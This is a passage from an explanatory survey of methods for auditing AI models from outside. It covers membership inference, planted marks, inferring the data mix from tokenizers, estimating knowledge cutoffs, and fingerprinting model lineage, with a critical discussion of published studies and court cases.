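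| Group of 100 articles | In the training data? | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Written in 2016 and used | Yes | 90 |
| Written in 2023 | No | 5 |
| Written in 2016 but left out | No | 88 |

The auditor's test detects old articles, whether or not they were in the training data. The 2023 articles have a high loss because they mention people and events absent from the model's training data, so the auditor concludes from the top two rows that the test catches 90% of training texts with only 5% false positives. The articles that matter in a dispute are in the bottom row, old ones that the developer might or might not have used, and there the false-positive rate is 88%. The auditor can't detect the mistake from the top two rows, and nobody can fill in the bottom row when the dataset is undisclosed.

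Duan and colleagues reproduced the effect. When the Wikipedia articles inside and outside the training data came from the same period, their best test had an AUC of 0.579 against the largest Pythia model. With the same model and test, the AUC rose to 0.796 when they replaced the outside articles with ones created from August 2023 onwards.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, then showed how widespread the problem was. They took eight datasets used to evaluate membership inference and tried to separate the training texts from the others without consulting any model. On every dataset, either a simple classifier that looked at which words a text contained or a program that searched for dates beat the best published result. At a 5% false-positive rate on WikiMIA, a popular set of Wikipedia articles, the best membership test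 caught 43% of training texts, while the word classifier caught nearly 95%.

Choosing texts from dates closer together reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. One of the eight datasets compared scientific papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain either "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a term from a conference's submission template.

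### The missing false-positive rate

Better datasets would make these tests easier to evaluate, but Zhang and colleagues argued that the tests still could not prove a case against a particular company. Proof would require a false-positive rate, which here means how often a book would look as suspicious as it does now if the company had trained the same model without it. Measuring that rate would require retraining the model many times without the book, and outsiders have neither the data nor the money to do that.

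Trying the test on other books does not measure how likely it is to wrongly flag the disputed one. Zhang and colleagues gave a deliberately extreme example. Suppose a model that was not trained on the disputed text is equally likely to have a loss of 0 or 1 on it, and always has a loss of 1 on every other text outside its training data. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would never wrongly flag those other texts, but it would wrongly flag the disputed text half the time.

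In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether a stronger test could produce a clearer signal. They trained many reference models on random halves of a collection, so that each text was in the data for some models and absent for others. They could then compare the loss on that text in the two cases. The team, led from Google DeepMind, trained more than 4,000 models with up to about a billion weights, and used 128 reference models for each of their main tests.

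The tests clearly beat guessing, but under ordinary training conditions the AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest model. Repeating data raised the AUC substantially, from 0.620 to 0.744 for one small model when the team trained it twice on half the data instead of once on all of it. These models are much smaller than commercial ones, so the exact figures may not carry over. Still, an outsider testing a commercial model would lack the matched reference models that made even these results possible.

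Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between the texts that a model could reproduce and those that membership inference detected. The two methods seem to detect different traces of training, so if one gives a negative result, the other is still worth trying.

### Testing many texts at once

A signal too weak to show that one text was in the training data may be strong enough when averaged over a thousand texts. Pratyush Maini and colleagues used this idea in 2024 when they proposed dataset inference for language models. They combine several membership scores, average them over a large set of suspect texts, and compare the result with the average for similar texts that the developer cannot have had.

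If scores follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.55 means that the averages for training texts and outside texts differ by about 0.18 standard deviations. That difference is too small to be useful for judging a single article. But averaging over 1,000 articles on each side reduces random variation enough that the same difference is about four times the standard error, and so very unlikely to arise by chance. The method worked on portions of the Pile, where the researchers had truly comparable texts that EleutherAI had set aside.

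A newspaper or novelist rarely has anything comparable. Maini's team suggested using unpublished drafts, but Zhang and colleagues objected that a final version is usually more polished than a draft, so a model may predict it better without having trained on either. Averaging over more texts makes this problem worse, because even a small difference in quality then looks statistically significant.

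Their other objection is that publishing a work changes the rest of the web. Suppose Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the novels from its training data, its model would still predict the published text better than a version about Leo Osborne, because it would have learned about Harry Potter from fan sites, reviews and news stories. The comparison would wrongly suggest that the model had trained on the books.

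### Marks planted before training

An owner can avoid both problems by planting something random and meaningless in a text before releasing it. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a news publisher adds a random nine-digit number to each article. The publisher later checks how well a model predicts that number compared with other numbers the publisher could have drawn.

If the model never trained on the article, the chosen number is no more likely than any other candidate to rank first. With K candidates, the chance that it ranks in the top k is therefore at most k/K. If there are 1,000 candidates and only a top-ten rank counts as evidence of training, the false-positive rate is at most 1%. The publisher doesn't need to know anything about the model or its training data. The guarantee requires only that the number was drawn at random and that the mark did not influence anything else the model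 learned from, which is why the mark should be meaningless and preferably hidden.

Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) turned this into a working system in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*. Their marks are invisible characters scattered between the words, so readers see the original text. Each mark has a cue and a reply, placed in different parts of a document. The auditor sends the model text containing the cue, checks whether it produces the reply, and repeats the test with the unused marks. A trusted body hands out the marks, and the owner records the choice in a form that cannot be altered, so nobody can wait for the results and then claim whichever mark did best.

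The team fine-tuned two open-weight models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, on sets of blog posts, poems and news articles. When only a few of 1,000 documents were marked, the models almost never produced the reply. For blog posts, the success rate rose steeply at around 40 marked posts for Llama and 60 for Mistral, and reached about 75% at 70 marked posts. There were no false positives.

The marks survived six standard data-cleaning procedures, but the system is not designed to withstand a developer who deliberately removes invisible characters. The experiments also covered only fine-tuning. Forty documents are 4% of a set of 1,000 but would be a tiny fraction of pretraining data, so the results don't show that a single author could detect the use of their work in pretraining.

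Planted marks cannot help with data that developers have already taken, because a mark can reach a model only through a marked copy. A novelist who marks a new edition today does not change the files in Books3 or the models that learned from them. The novelist also cannot treat an unusual sentence in the old edition as a mark, because nobody drew it at random from a recorded list of alternatives, so k/K cannot be calculated. For older works, getting the model to reproduce the text is the only one of Zhang and colleagues' recommended methods still available.

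### The O'Reilly books

A widely reported accusation against OpenAI rests on membership inference. The AI Disclosures Project, a programme of the US-based Social Science Research Council, tested OpenAI's models on 34 books from the technical publisher O'Reilly Media. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) describes the test, which used a method called DE-COP. Testers give the model a multiple-choice question containing a passage from a book and paraphrases of it, and the model has to pick the original. If it does better on books published before its training cutoff than on later ones, that suggests it trained on the earlier books.

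GPT-4o had an AUC of 0.82 on text behind O'Reilly's paywall. According to heise online's *OpenAI under suspicion*, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.54, close to guessing, and did relatively better on the free samples. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had used Library Genesis, a pirate library that holds all 34 books.

Language changes over time, so a model may tell earlier books from later ones by their language rather than by having seen them in training. Das and colleagues had already said they expected a book dataset from the creators of DE-COP to have this problem. Rosenblat and colleagues tried to control for it by testing GPT-4o Mini, a smaller model with the same cutoff, which showed no sign of recognising the books. They reasoned that if changes in language fully explained the larger model's results, the smaller model should have benefited too. This helps, but GPT-4o Mini is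 also weaker and may be worse at using such clues.

The sample is also small, with 34 books from one publisher divided between two periods. Even a sound positive result would not show how OpenAI obtained the text. It could have picked up paywalled passages from websites that copied them or from customers who pasted them into ChatGPT.

One of the three researchers, Tim O'Reilly, runs the company that sells the books. On O'Reilly Media's website, he said he had earlier suggested to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a way of tracing sources that could support payments to creators, and had never heard back. His interest in the result is a reason for others to repeat the work, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong. eWeek's *AI Controversy* quoted the researchers as writing that "this is likely a systematic issue", which 34 books from one publisher cannot establish. Rosenblat and colleagues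 were more careful in one version of their abstract, where they asked only whether the models "show recognition" of the books and called the sample small. The study is a good reason to ask OpenAI what it used, but it doesn't prove that the books were in the training data.

### Images and video

Journalists have investigated image and video generators mostly by prompting them and examining the results. In September 2025 the *Washington Post* published tests of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Slashdot's *Is OpenAI's Video-Generating Tool 'Sora' Scraping Unauthorized YouTube Clips?* quoted the *Post*'s report at length. OpenAI had said only that it trained Sora on "publicly available and licensed data". The reporters generated hundreds of videos, many from simple prompts. Some closely resembled the Netflix series *Wednesday* or the video game Minecraft, and others included film studios' logos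 or other companies' watermarks.

Watermarks are the most informative of these. Someone asking for a basketball clip has little reason to want a broadcaster's logo in the corner, so its appearance suggests that the training data contained many videos with that logo. The logo doesn't identify a particular video or show that the videos came from the broadcaster, because fans repost marked clips online. A recognisable character is weaker evidence of a particular source, since Sora could have learned what Wednesday Addams looks like from trailers, adverts and parodies without training on any episode.

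The *Post*'s tests also had no counterpart to the 100-word rule or to the books published too late for training. Viewers judged the resemblance by eye, and nobody had measured how often Sora would produce an equally close match to a video it had never learned from. Marques Brownlee, who reviews technology on YouTube, had the same difficulty when Sora generated a reviewer's desk with a plant much like one in his own videos. Kevin Okemwa reported for Windows Central that Brownlee concluded "I don't know" after wondering whether the plant was in the training data or the match was a coincidence.

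Stronger evidence is possible for images. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got Stable Diffusion to reproduce around 100 of its training images almost exactly. They could check each one against LAION's public dataset, but outsiders can't do this for Sora because its training data isn't public.

### In court

In the leading cases, developers mostly did not deny using the works. Courts have therefore treated reproduced text more as evidence of whether a model contains copies or outputs them to users than as proof of training.

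Two American rulings from June 2025 went well for the developers partly because, as Ahmed and colleagues note, neither group of authors had shown substantial extraction of their work. Both judges found the training itself to be fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge noted that nobody had got Llama to produce more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge assumed that Anthropic's models retained compressed copies of the books, but the plaintiffs had not claimed that any copies reached users.

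The effort needed to extract the text also matters. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, it attached 100 examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had exploited a bug. Cooper and colleagues see some merit in this kind of argument. They think the case against the developer is stronger if simple requests produce the text, and that someone who makes thousands of attempts to extract a copy should probably bear some of the responsibility.

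GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, obtained the lyrics of nine songs from ChatGPT with simple requests. In November 2025, a Munich court reasoned that the lyrics were too long and complex for ChatGPT to have reproduced them by coincidence. It held that both the outputs and the memorised lyrics inside the model were infringing copies, and that OpenAI, not the user, was responsible. OpenAI appealed.

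A week earlier, the High Court in London had taken a different view of what a model contains. Getty Images had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, which sometimes generated pictures with Getty's watermarks. The judge found that some of these pictures infringed Getty's trade marks, but that the model was not an infringing copy, because its weights did not store Getty's photographs.

Memorisation also makes it hard for authors to sue as a group. American class actions require the members' claims to have enough in common, and Cooper and colleagues argue that claims about memorisation do not, because the amount memorised varies by book and by model. For example, Coates and Kadrey were both plaintiffs against Meta. With enough lead-in text, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce most of Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* piece by piece, but it has memorised hardly any of Kadrey's *Sandman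 Slim*.

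## What was the training data made of overall?

Even a perfect test for single works would not show how much of a dataset is computer code or how much is in Hindi. Those shares influence what a model does well and which users it serves badly, but developers usually keep the shares private even when they publish the model's weights. Outsiders can estimate them from the tokenizer, text that the model writes, or the weights. The tokenizer gives the most precise estimates, but they describe the text that the developer used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model.

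### Estimating the mix from a tokenizer

Most developers build their tokenizers with an algorithm called byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters, or the bytes that encode them, and counts every adjacent pair in a large sample of text. It merges the most frequent pair into a new token, then recounts and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the planned size, often 100,000 tokens or more. Companies often publish the list of merges, even for closed models, so that customers can work out what a request will cost.

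Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Data Mixture Inference* that the order of the merges is enough to estimate the mix of text. The 52nd merge in GPT-4o's tokenizer, for example, joins a semicolon to a line break. Lines end that way in many programming languages, so OpenAI's sample must have contained a lot of code.

To see how the estimate works, suppose a developer built a tokenizer from English and Spanish text in unknown proportions, and its first three merges were t+h, d+e and a+n. An auditor counts letter pairs in separate samples of the two languages. The counts below are invented, and x is the share of English in the developer's text.

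| Pair | Per 1,000 characters of English | Per 1,000 characters of Spanish | In the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| t+h | 30 | 0 | 30x |
| d+e | 5 | 25 | 25 − 20x |
| a+n | 15 | 10 | 10 + 5x |
| o+s | 6 | 21 | 21 − 15x |

- The first merge was t+h, so that pair was at least as common as d+e. This means 30x ≥ 25 − 20x, so English made up at least 50% of the text.
- The second was d+e, which beat a+n. This means 25 − 20x ≥ 10 + 5x, so English made up at most 60%.
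- The third was a+n, which beat o+s. This means 10 + 5x ≥ 21 − 15x, so English made up at least 55%.

Three merges have narrowed the share of English to between 55% and 60%. No two of these pairs share a letter, so merging one doesn't change the count of another. In real text, a merge often changes the counts of other pairs, so the auditor has to recount after each one.

For commercial tokenizers, Hayase and colleagues used 116 categories, covering natural languages, code and several kinds of English text. An auditor's samples never match the developer's text exactly, so usually no mix satisfies every inequality. The team therefore used linear programming to find the mix that violates the inequalities by the smallest total amount.

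The researchers tested the method on tokenizers they had built from text mixed in known proportions. With ten languages, the typical error was about 0.015 percentage points per language, compared with roughly 12 for random guessing. With five kinds of text (web pages, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code), the error was about 1.3 points, because different kinds of English share most of their vocabulary. These tests favoured the method, since the researchers' samples came from the same sources as the tokenizers' text. When they built the tokenizers from web pages but counted pairs in Wikipedia articles, the error for ten languages rose to about 1.7 points.

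The estimates for commercial tokenizers agreed with much of what the companies had disclosed. The training data for GPT-2's tokenizer was an estimated 99% English, including 15% books, although OpenAI had not deliberately collected any books. The estimates for GPT-3.5's tokenizer were about 63% code and only 3% non-English text, while the estimate for GPT-4o's was 39% non-English text. Anthropic had disclosed very little about the data behind its early Claude models, and the estimate for their tokenizer was about 58% code.

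### When the tokenizer's data differs from the model's

These figures may not describe the model's own training data, and Meta's first Llama model is the clearest example. Meta reported that 4.5% of the model's training data came from books and 82% from two collections of web pages. Hayase and colleagues estimated that the tokenizer's data was 23% books and 11% English web pages. They suspect that Meta used a different mix for the tokenizer, favouring books because their vocabulary is more standard. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) lists the tokenizer's data as Llama's pretraining data. Both accounts could be right if Meta used the same collection for the tokenizer and the model, but in different proportions. The estimate could also be wrong, since the method is worst at separating kinds of English.

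Developers also reuse each other's tokenizers. Llama 3's tokenizer starts with all 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's, so those merges reflect OpenAI's data. Hayase and colleagues analysed only the 27,744 merges that Meta had added, and estimated that about 48% of the text they were learned from was non-English.

Later work has tried to estimate how common individual tokens were. Byte-pair encoding tends to give frequent tokens low numbers because it creates them first. In *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) learned the relation between number and frequency from public text. They applied it to the tokenizer of SmolLM, an earlier model in the SmolLM3 family, whose training text is public. They then added up their token estimates to get the overall mix, with an average relative error of about 6%, compared with 9% for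 Hayase's method.

Few such checks are possible, because developers rarely publish both a tokenizer and its data. Zhang and Ren's team includes members of Alibaba's Qwen group, yet the paper lists Qwen among the models whose data is unavailable for checking. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) uses rare tokens more narrowly, to test whether a particular dataset was part of the tokenizer's training text.

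Developers could make all of this harder. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) points out that a model can run without its merge list, so a developer could publish only the vocabulary. But tokens are usually numbered in merge order, so the developer would also have to renumber them. Another option is to keep the tokenizer private, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.

### Odd tokens

If a tokenizer and a model are trained on different data, some tokens may hardly ever appear in the model's training data. When users asked GPT-4 to repeat the string " davidjl", it answered with something like "jndl" or "JDL". Willison, in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, suggested that the string came from a Reddit user with a similar name, who had posted 163,477 times in a forum where people count upwards together. Probably the name was common enough in the tokenizer's training data to become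 a single token, while little or none of that forum was in the model's training data.

Open weights make such tokens easier to find. Each token has its own row of numbers in the weights, called an embedding, and training does little to make that row useful if the token never comes up. A researcher can look for rows that resemble those of tokens known to be unused, then ask the model to repeat the suspected tokens. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, automated this kind of search and ran it on many popular models. A program described in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) groups similar embeddings instead. It found about 63% of the odd tokens on average across eight models, so finding none would be weak evidence that a model has none.

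The best-known odd tokens are in the tokenizer that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o and still used for GPT-5. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that six experts labeled every Chinese token in it longer than two characters and classed 773 of them, or 46.6%, as pollution, mostly phrases from gambling and pornography sites. The share was 1% in Qwen's tokenizer and 0.17% in DeepSeek's. GPT-4o could repeat only 54% of the polluted tokens, compared with 96% of normal ones.

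GPT-4's older tokenizer had no polluted tokens, which the team thought might indicate cleaner data. This is weak evidence, because the tokenizer has few long Chinese tokens that could have been spam. Llama 3's tokenizer contains all of GPT-4's merges and has only about 100 long Chinese tokens, so GPT-4's can have no more than that.

The team also estimated how much spam OpenAI had collected, using a simpler form of the frequency method. On mC4, a public multilingual dataset, they estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted, when the true figure was 2.14%. For GPT-4o, they used the name of a Japanese adult-film actress, which has its own token, to estimate that pages related to her made up about 0.5% of the Chinese training data. As a check, they mixed such pages into the Pile at that rate and built a new tokenizer from the mixture. Her name was token number 181,497 in the new tokenizer,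 compared with 185,946 in OpenAI's.

This makes the estimate plausible, but it assumes the rest of OpenAI's text resembled the Pile, and the team acknowledges it cannot verify the result. The paper's claim that her name appears about 2.6 times as often as a polite Chinese "hello" looks like a mistake. The two tokens have nearly the same number, so the method should give them similar frequencies. The ratio seems to come from weighting tokens by length, since the name has five characters and the greeting two.

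None of this shows that the spam reached the models, because OpenAI could have removed it after building the tokenizer. In August 2025, OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, which allowed a better test. Its model card, *gpt-oss*, describes the data only as trillions of tokens of text "with a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge". The model shares most of its vocabulary with GPT-5.

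*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a post from September 2025, found that some spam tokens had unusually large embeddings in GPT-oss, which suggests that the model had trained on them. It then tested several OpenAI models by asking them to translate about 50 of these tokens, four times each. GPT-5 was right every time on 18 of them and wrong every time on 19. A model receives a token as a single unit, without the characters inside it, so a reliable translation is good evidence that the token appeared in training.

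The source of the phrases is less clear. Tokens that the models recognised tended to appear more often on GitHub, which hosts both spam and lists of phrases for moderators to block, so OpenAI may have trained on the phrases without using any adult websites. One reader objected that many things affect the size of an embedding, which is a fair criticism of how the author picked the tokens but does not undermine the translations.

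### Sampling what a model writes

When a model's tokenizer is private, an auditor can have the model generate a lot of text and see what it is about. In *LLMSurgeon*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) used prompts meant to leave the subject open, then had a classifier sort the generated text into domains such as web pages, code and books. Classifiers make predictable mistakes, so the team measured how often theirs confused each pair of domains and used those rates to correct the totals.

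Across six broad domains, the estimated mix overlapped with the true one by 94% to 95% for three of four general models, and by 79% for the fourth. Across 87 programming languages, the overlap was only 30%. High overlap can hide large errors in smaller categories. The overlap for OLMo 3, which the team kept back as a final test, was 86% because the estimate for web pages was close (75% against a true 77%). But the method estimated books at 3% of the data when they were nearly 13%, and Wikipedia at 8% when it was 0.04%.

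The results also depend heavily on the prompts. Asking for explanatory writing cut the overlap for one small OLMo model from 94% to 23%. Fine-tuning a model as a chatbot changes what it tends to write, which Luo and colleagues acknowledge could distort the estimates. Most commercial models have had such training, so the results on base models probably overstate how well the method works on commercial ones.

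### Finding text that fits the weights

If a developer publishes the weights of both a base model and its fine-tuned version, an auditor can subtract one from the other to see exactly how fine-tuning changed them. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025), Morris, Yin and colleagues used this difference to search for text that would have changed the weights in a similar way.

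1. They collected a pool of public text and had the fine-tuned model label it, for instance by assigning each passage to a news category.
2. For each passage they calculated the gradient, which gives the direction in which training on that passage would push the weights. To save computing power, they used only the model's last layer.
3. They repeated this at points along a straight line between the two models, as a stand-in for the missing stages of training.
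4. They picked passages one at a time so that their combined push pointed from the base model towards the fine-tuned one. Simply taking the passages with the best individual scores worked badly, because they were too alike.

The team tested the selection by training a new model on it. A news article classifier trained on 1,000 selected Wikipedia passages reached 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for random passages and 88% for the real training data. Results were weaker on two other tasks, including film reviews, where the selected passages gave 64% and the real data 81%.

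The method finds useful substitutes for the original data, because it can only choose from the pool and because many different sets of text would push the weights in nearly the same direction. In an experiment with Llama 3.2, the selected text trained a much better model than random text did, but it was hardly any more similar to the original data by the team's measures. When the team added some of the original data to the pool, the selections became more similar to it. The method might therefore help locate a public dataset that a developer used, but a good match does not show that the developer used those particular documents.

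Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, estimated only the proportions of different categories in the fine-tuning data. Their average error was about 5 percentage points per category for BERT and 10 for GPT-2, compared with 15 for guessing equal shares. They knew the possible categories in advance and could draw examples from the same source as the training data. The best version of the method also required fine-tuning many practice models on data with known proportions. An outsider studying a large commercial model would rarely have these advantages, and would first need to know which base model it was fine-tuned from.

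### Dating the data

Developers often state a knowledge cutoff, the date at which their training data ends. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, distinguished this from the effective cutoff, the date of the version of a particular source that best matches what the model learned. They estimated it by checking which dated version the model predicts best. For Wikipedia, the effective cutoff might be a year or more before the stated one. One reason is that new snapshots of Common Crawl include many old pages. Another is that developers try to remove duplicates but miss slightly different versions of the same page, so older versions can outnumber the latest one.

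That method needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used questions instead. They had a DeepSeek model draft about 8,400 questions from news articles published between 2021 and 2025, then checked them by hand and kept 1,713 whose answers nobody could have reliably predicted. They asked each model the questions and used a statistical method to find dates after which the answers suddenly got worse.

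| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Dates when answers got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | June 2024 | September 2023 |

Asking a model for its training data cutoff is much less reliable. Grok 4's answer was a year too early, and gpt-oss-120b's was September 2021.

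Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the earlier of two dates may mark the end of one stage of training. The drop in early 2023 fits that explanation poorly, because it also appears, within a week, in models from Mistral and Moonshot AI, and four companies are unlikely to have ended a stage at the same time by chance. They may have relied on the same web snapshot, or the questions may get harder at that point. Refusals also complicate the dates, because a model can decline a question it could have answered. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 29% of questions before February 2023 and 47% of those between its two dates.

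People also go on writing about an event for years, so a dataset collected in June contains far less about May than one collected later would. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that models' accuracy on medical guidelines declined steadily as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the stated cutoff. A model can therefore know little about the months before its stated cutoff even when the developer has stated it truthfully. If a model can reliably describe unpredictable events from after its stated cutoff without searching the web, that is much stronger evidence that the date is wrong.

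## Do two models share an ancestor?

Two models are related if one started from the other's weights, or if both started from a third model's weights. Training on much the same data does not make them related. Ancestry matters to the developer of the original model, whose licence may require credit or forbid certain uses, and to users, because a model can inherit a bias or a hidden backdoor along with the weights.

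If both models are open-weight, an outsider can compare their weights directly with little effort, but the result is easy to misread. In January 2026 the head of a Korean start-up misread such a comparison and publicly accused another company of copying. He apologised two days later.

### Why relatives stay aligned

Each developer starts pretraining by setting a model's billions of weights to newly drawn random numbers, so there is no reason to expect weights in the same position in two developers' models to be similar. Training changes the weights a great deal but does not make them match position by position, because the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. The unit that responds most strongly to French text might be number 12 in one model and number 9,405 in another.

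Fine-tuning starts from a trained model's weights and usually changes them only slightly. Each unit keeps its position and most of its function, so the parent and child models remain similar when compared weight by weight.

Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *HuRef*, measured the effect with cosine similarity. They wrote out all the weights of each model as one long list, a for the first model and b for the second:

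cosine = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's entries. Identical lists have a cosine of 1, and unrelated random lists have a cosine near 0. The team compared LLaMA-7B, from Meta's first Llama family, with ten models that other developers had trained from it, including chatbots, a medical model, a model that accepts images, and two models trained further on Chinese text. All ten scored between 0.9958 and 0.9998. Four models with the same architecture but separate origins, including Meta's own successor, Llama 2, scored between 0.0095 and 0.0151.

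The team also tried to remove the resemblance by fine-tuning a LLaMA descendant with a penalty on its similarity to the original. When the cosine similarity reached 0.97, the model's average score on eight standard tests had dropped from about 63% to 40%. At 0.87 the score was 33%, and the model was more or less guessing. This was only one method on one model, but it suggests that a model's abilities depend on its weights staying close to their pretrained values.

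Other researchers have found much lower cosines for real descendants. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a cosine of 0.025 between Llama 2 7B and WizardMath, a mathematics model fine-tuned from it, and 0.01 for Code Llama, which Meta trained from Llama 2 on a further 500 billion tokens. The weights probably had not moved that far. Both descendants add tokens to Llama 2's vocabulary, and each new token inserts extra numbers into the list, so later entries no longer line up between the two models. The two Chinese models in *HuRef* also had larger vocabularies but scored above 0.99, presumably because that team lined up the weights correctly. An auditor who gets a cosine near zero should check that the weights line up before concluding that two models are unrelated.

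### Other ways to compare

Cosine similarity needs two models of the same shape. Developers often change the shape, for instance by removing layers, so researchers have looked for traits that survive such changes.

One option is to ignore individual weights and measure only how widely they vary. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which relates tokens to one another, and its main weights form four grids, or matrices, known as query, key, value and output. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, calculate the standard deviation of each matrix M in every layer:

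σ₁ = std(M₁), σ₂ = std(M₂), …, σ_L = std(M_L)

For each type of matrix, this gives a curve from the first layer to the last. The team rescales every curve to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then calculates the correlation between the two models' curves. If one model has fewer layers, it stretches that model's curve to match the length of the other.

The curves stayed similar even after Qwen-1.8B, an ordinary model, was converted into a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. But the method reduces billions of weights to a few hundred numbers at most, and unrelated models can have similar curves. Most pairs among twelve models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The team warns that the method may not work on models with fewer than a billion weights.

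Singular values keep more of the information. A matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and the singular values are those amounts. Any matrix W can be written as

W = U × S × Vᵀ

where U and V only rotate or reflect, and S contains the singular values. Rotating the coordinates changes nearly every number in W but leaves S alone. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) describes two fingerprints that use singular values of attention weights, SELF and GhostSpec. GhostSpec can also compare models with different numbers of layers. The paper notes that such methods may still fail after very large changes to the weights or the structure.

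Zhang, Liu and their colleagues avoid comparing weights at all. Their method, REEF, compares activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They give both models the same 200 questions and record the activations at one layer. For each model they then build a table showing how similar the activations are for every pair of questions. The final score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), measures how well the two tables agree:

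CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) × HSIC(Y, Y))

X and Y are the two sets of activations. To calculate HSIC, the team centres both tables by subtracting averages, multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. The tables have one row and one column per question, whatever the size of the model, so the models can have different shapes.

Models derived from Llama 2 7B had an average CKA of 0.96 with it across all layers, while unrelated models had 0.24. Llemma, a mathematics model, scored 0.996 even after about 700 billion tokens of further training. The score also stayed high after the team pruned up to 90% of the weights in some parts of the model. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar fingerprint based on how a model's activations differ between harmful and harmless requests.

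Models can have similar activations without sharing any weights. REEF scored FuseLLM 0.67 and 0.62 against two models whose output probabilities had helped train it, although FuseLLM's weights came from Llama 2. The team counted these as correct identifications, but they are false positives if the question is whether the models share weights. The three scores for another such model, FuseChat, are doubtful because they match those of three pruned Llama models to four decimal places, which looks like a copying mistake.

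### Removing what all models share

Training gives all models some structure in common, so any measure that includes this structure will make unrelated models look alike. In *Training Leaves Traces* (August 2026), Thakur and Khoury subtract one such shared pattern before comparing models.

Their method uses the part of each layer that comes after attention. One matrix, W_in, leads into a set of hidden units and another, W_out, leads out of them. Multiplying the two gives a square matrix M = W_out × W_in, which stays the same if someone renumbers the hidden units. In current models, this part of the layer adds a correction to its input and does not replace it. Thakur and Khoury found that training such layers concentrates M along its diagonal, whoever does the training. They remove this shared component:

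R = M − (tr(M) / d) × I

tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, d is the number of rows in M, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The lineage score is the average cosine between the R matrices of corresponding layers. In a test on small language models, the average similarity between independent models was 0.027 without the subtraction and 0.0015 with it.

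The score separated related from unrelated models perfectly on two benchmarks, one with 45 pairs of small language models and one with 52 pairs of even smaller networks. Models distilled from a parent's outputs scored about 0.002, as they should, since they inherited no weights. But plain cosine similarity also had a perfect AUC on both benchmarks, so these results alone don't show that the new score is better. Its advantage appeared when the researchers rearranged the weights without changing what the models computed.

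Other methods did worse. CKA had AUCs of 0.83 and 0.86, perhaps because the independent models were trained on the same text and so had similar activations. A simple comparison of singular values had an AUC of 0.73 on the language models.

Thakur and Khoury also compared Llama 2 7B with ten public models and classified all of them correctly. Llama 2's chat version and the chatbot Vicuna both scored above 0.99. Code Llama scored 0.336, much lower but still far above the seven unrelated models. The paper's text gives all seven scores as below 0.00005, but its table lists one at 0.0004.

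Seven unrelated models are too few to calculate a convincing error rate. Even if the suspect were also unrelated, it would have a 1 in 8 chance of scoring highest of the eight. Another fingerprint, from *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026), made no mistakes in a larger test of 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, but its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%.

| Signal | What the auditor compares | What it survives | Main weakness |
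|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of weights | Each weight with its counterpart | Ordinary fine-tuning | Needs matching shapes and positions |
| Standard-deviation curves | Spread of the weights in each layer | Long further training, conversion to a mixture of experts | Unrelated models can look similar |
| Singular values | How strongly each matrix stretches its inputs | Fine-tuning, rotated weights | May fail after large changes |
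| Activation similarity | Internal responses to the same texts | Heavy fine-tuning, pruning | Can be high without shared weights |
| Centred residual signatures | Products of matrices, minus the shared pattern | Fine-tuning, pruning, renumbered units | Needs the same depth and width |

Disguising a model can defeat some fingerprints, so a low score does not prove that two models are unrelated. Even when the score is high, an auditor needs release dates or other records to tell which model came first.

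### A test with a known false-positive rate

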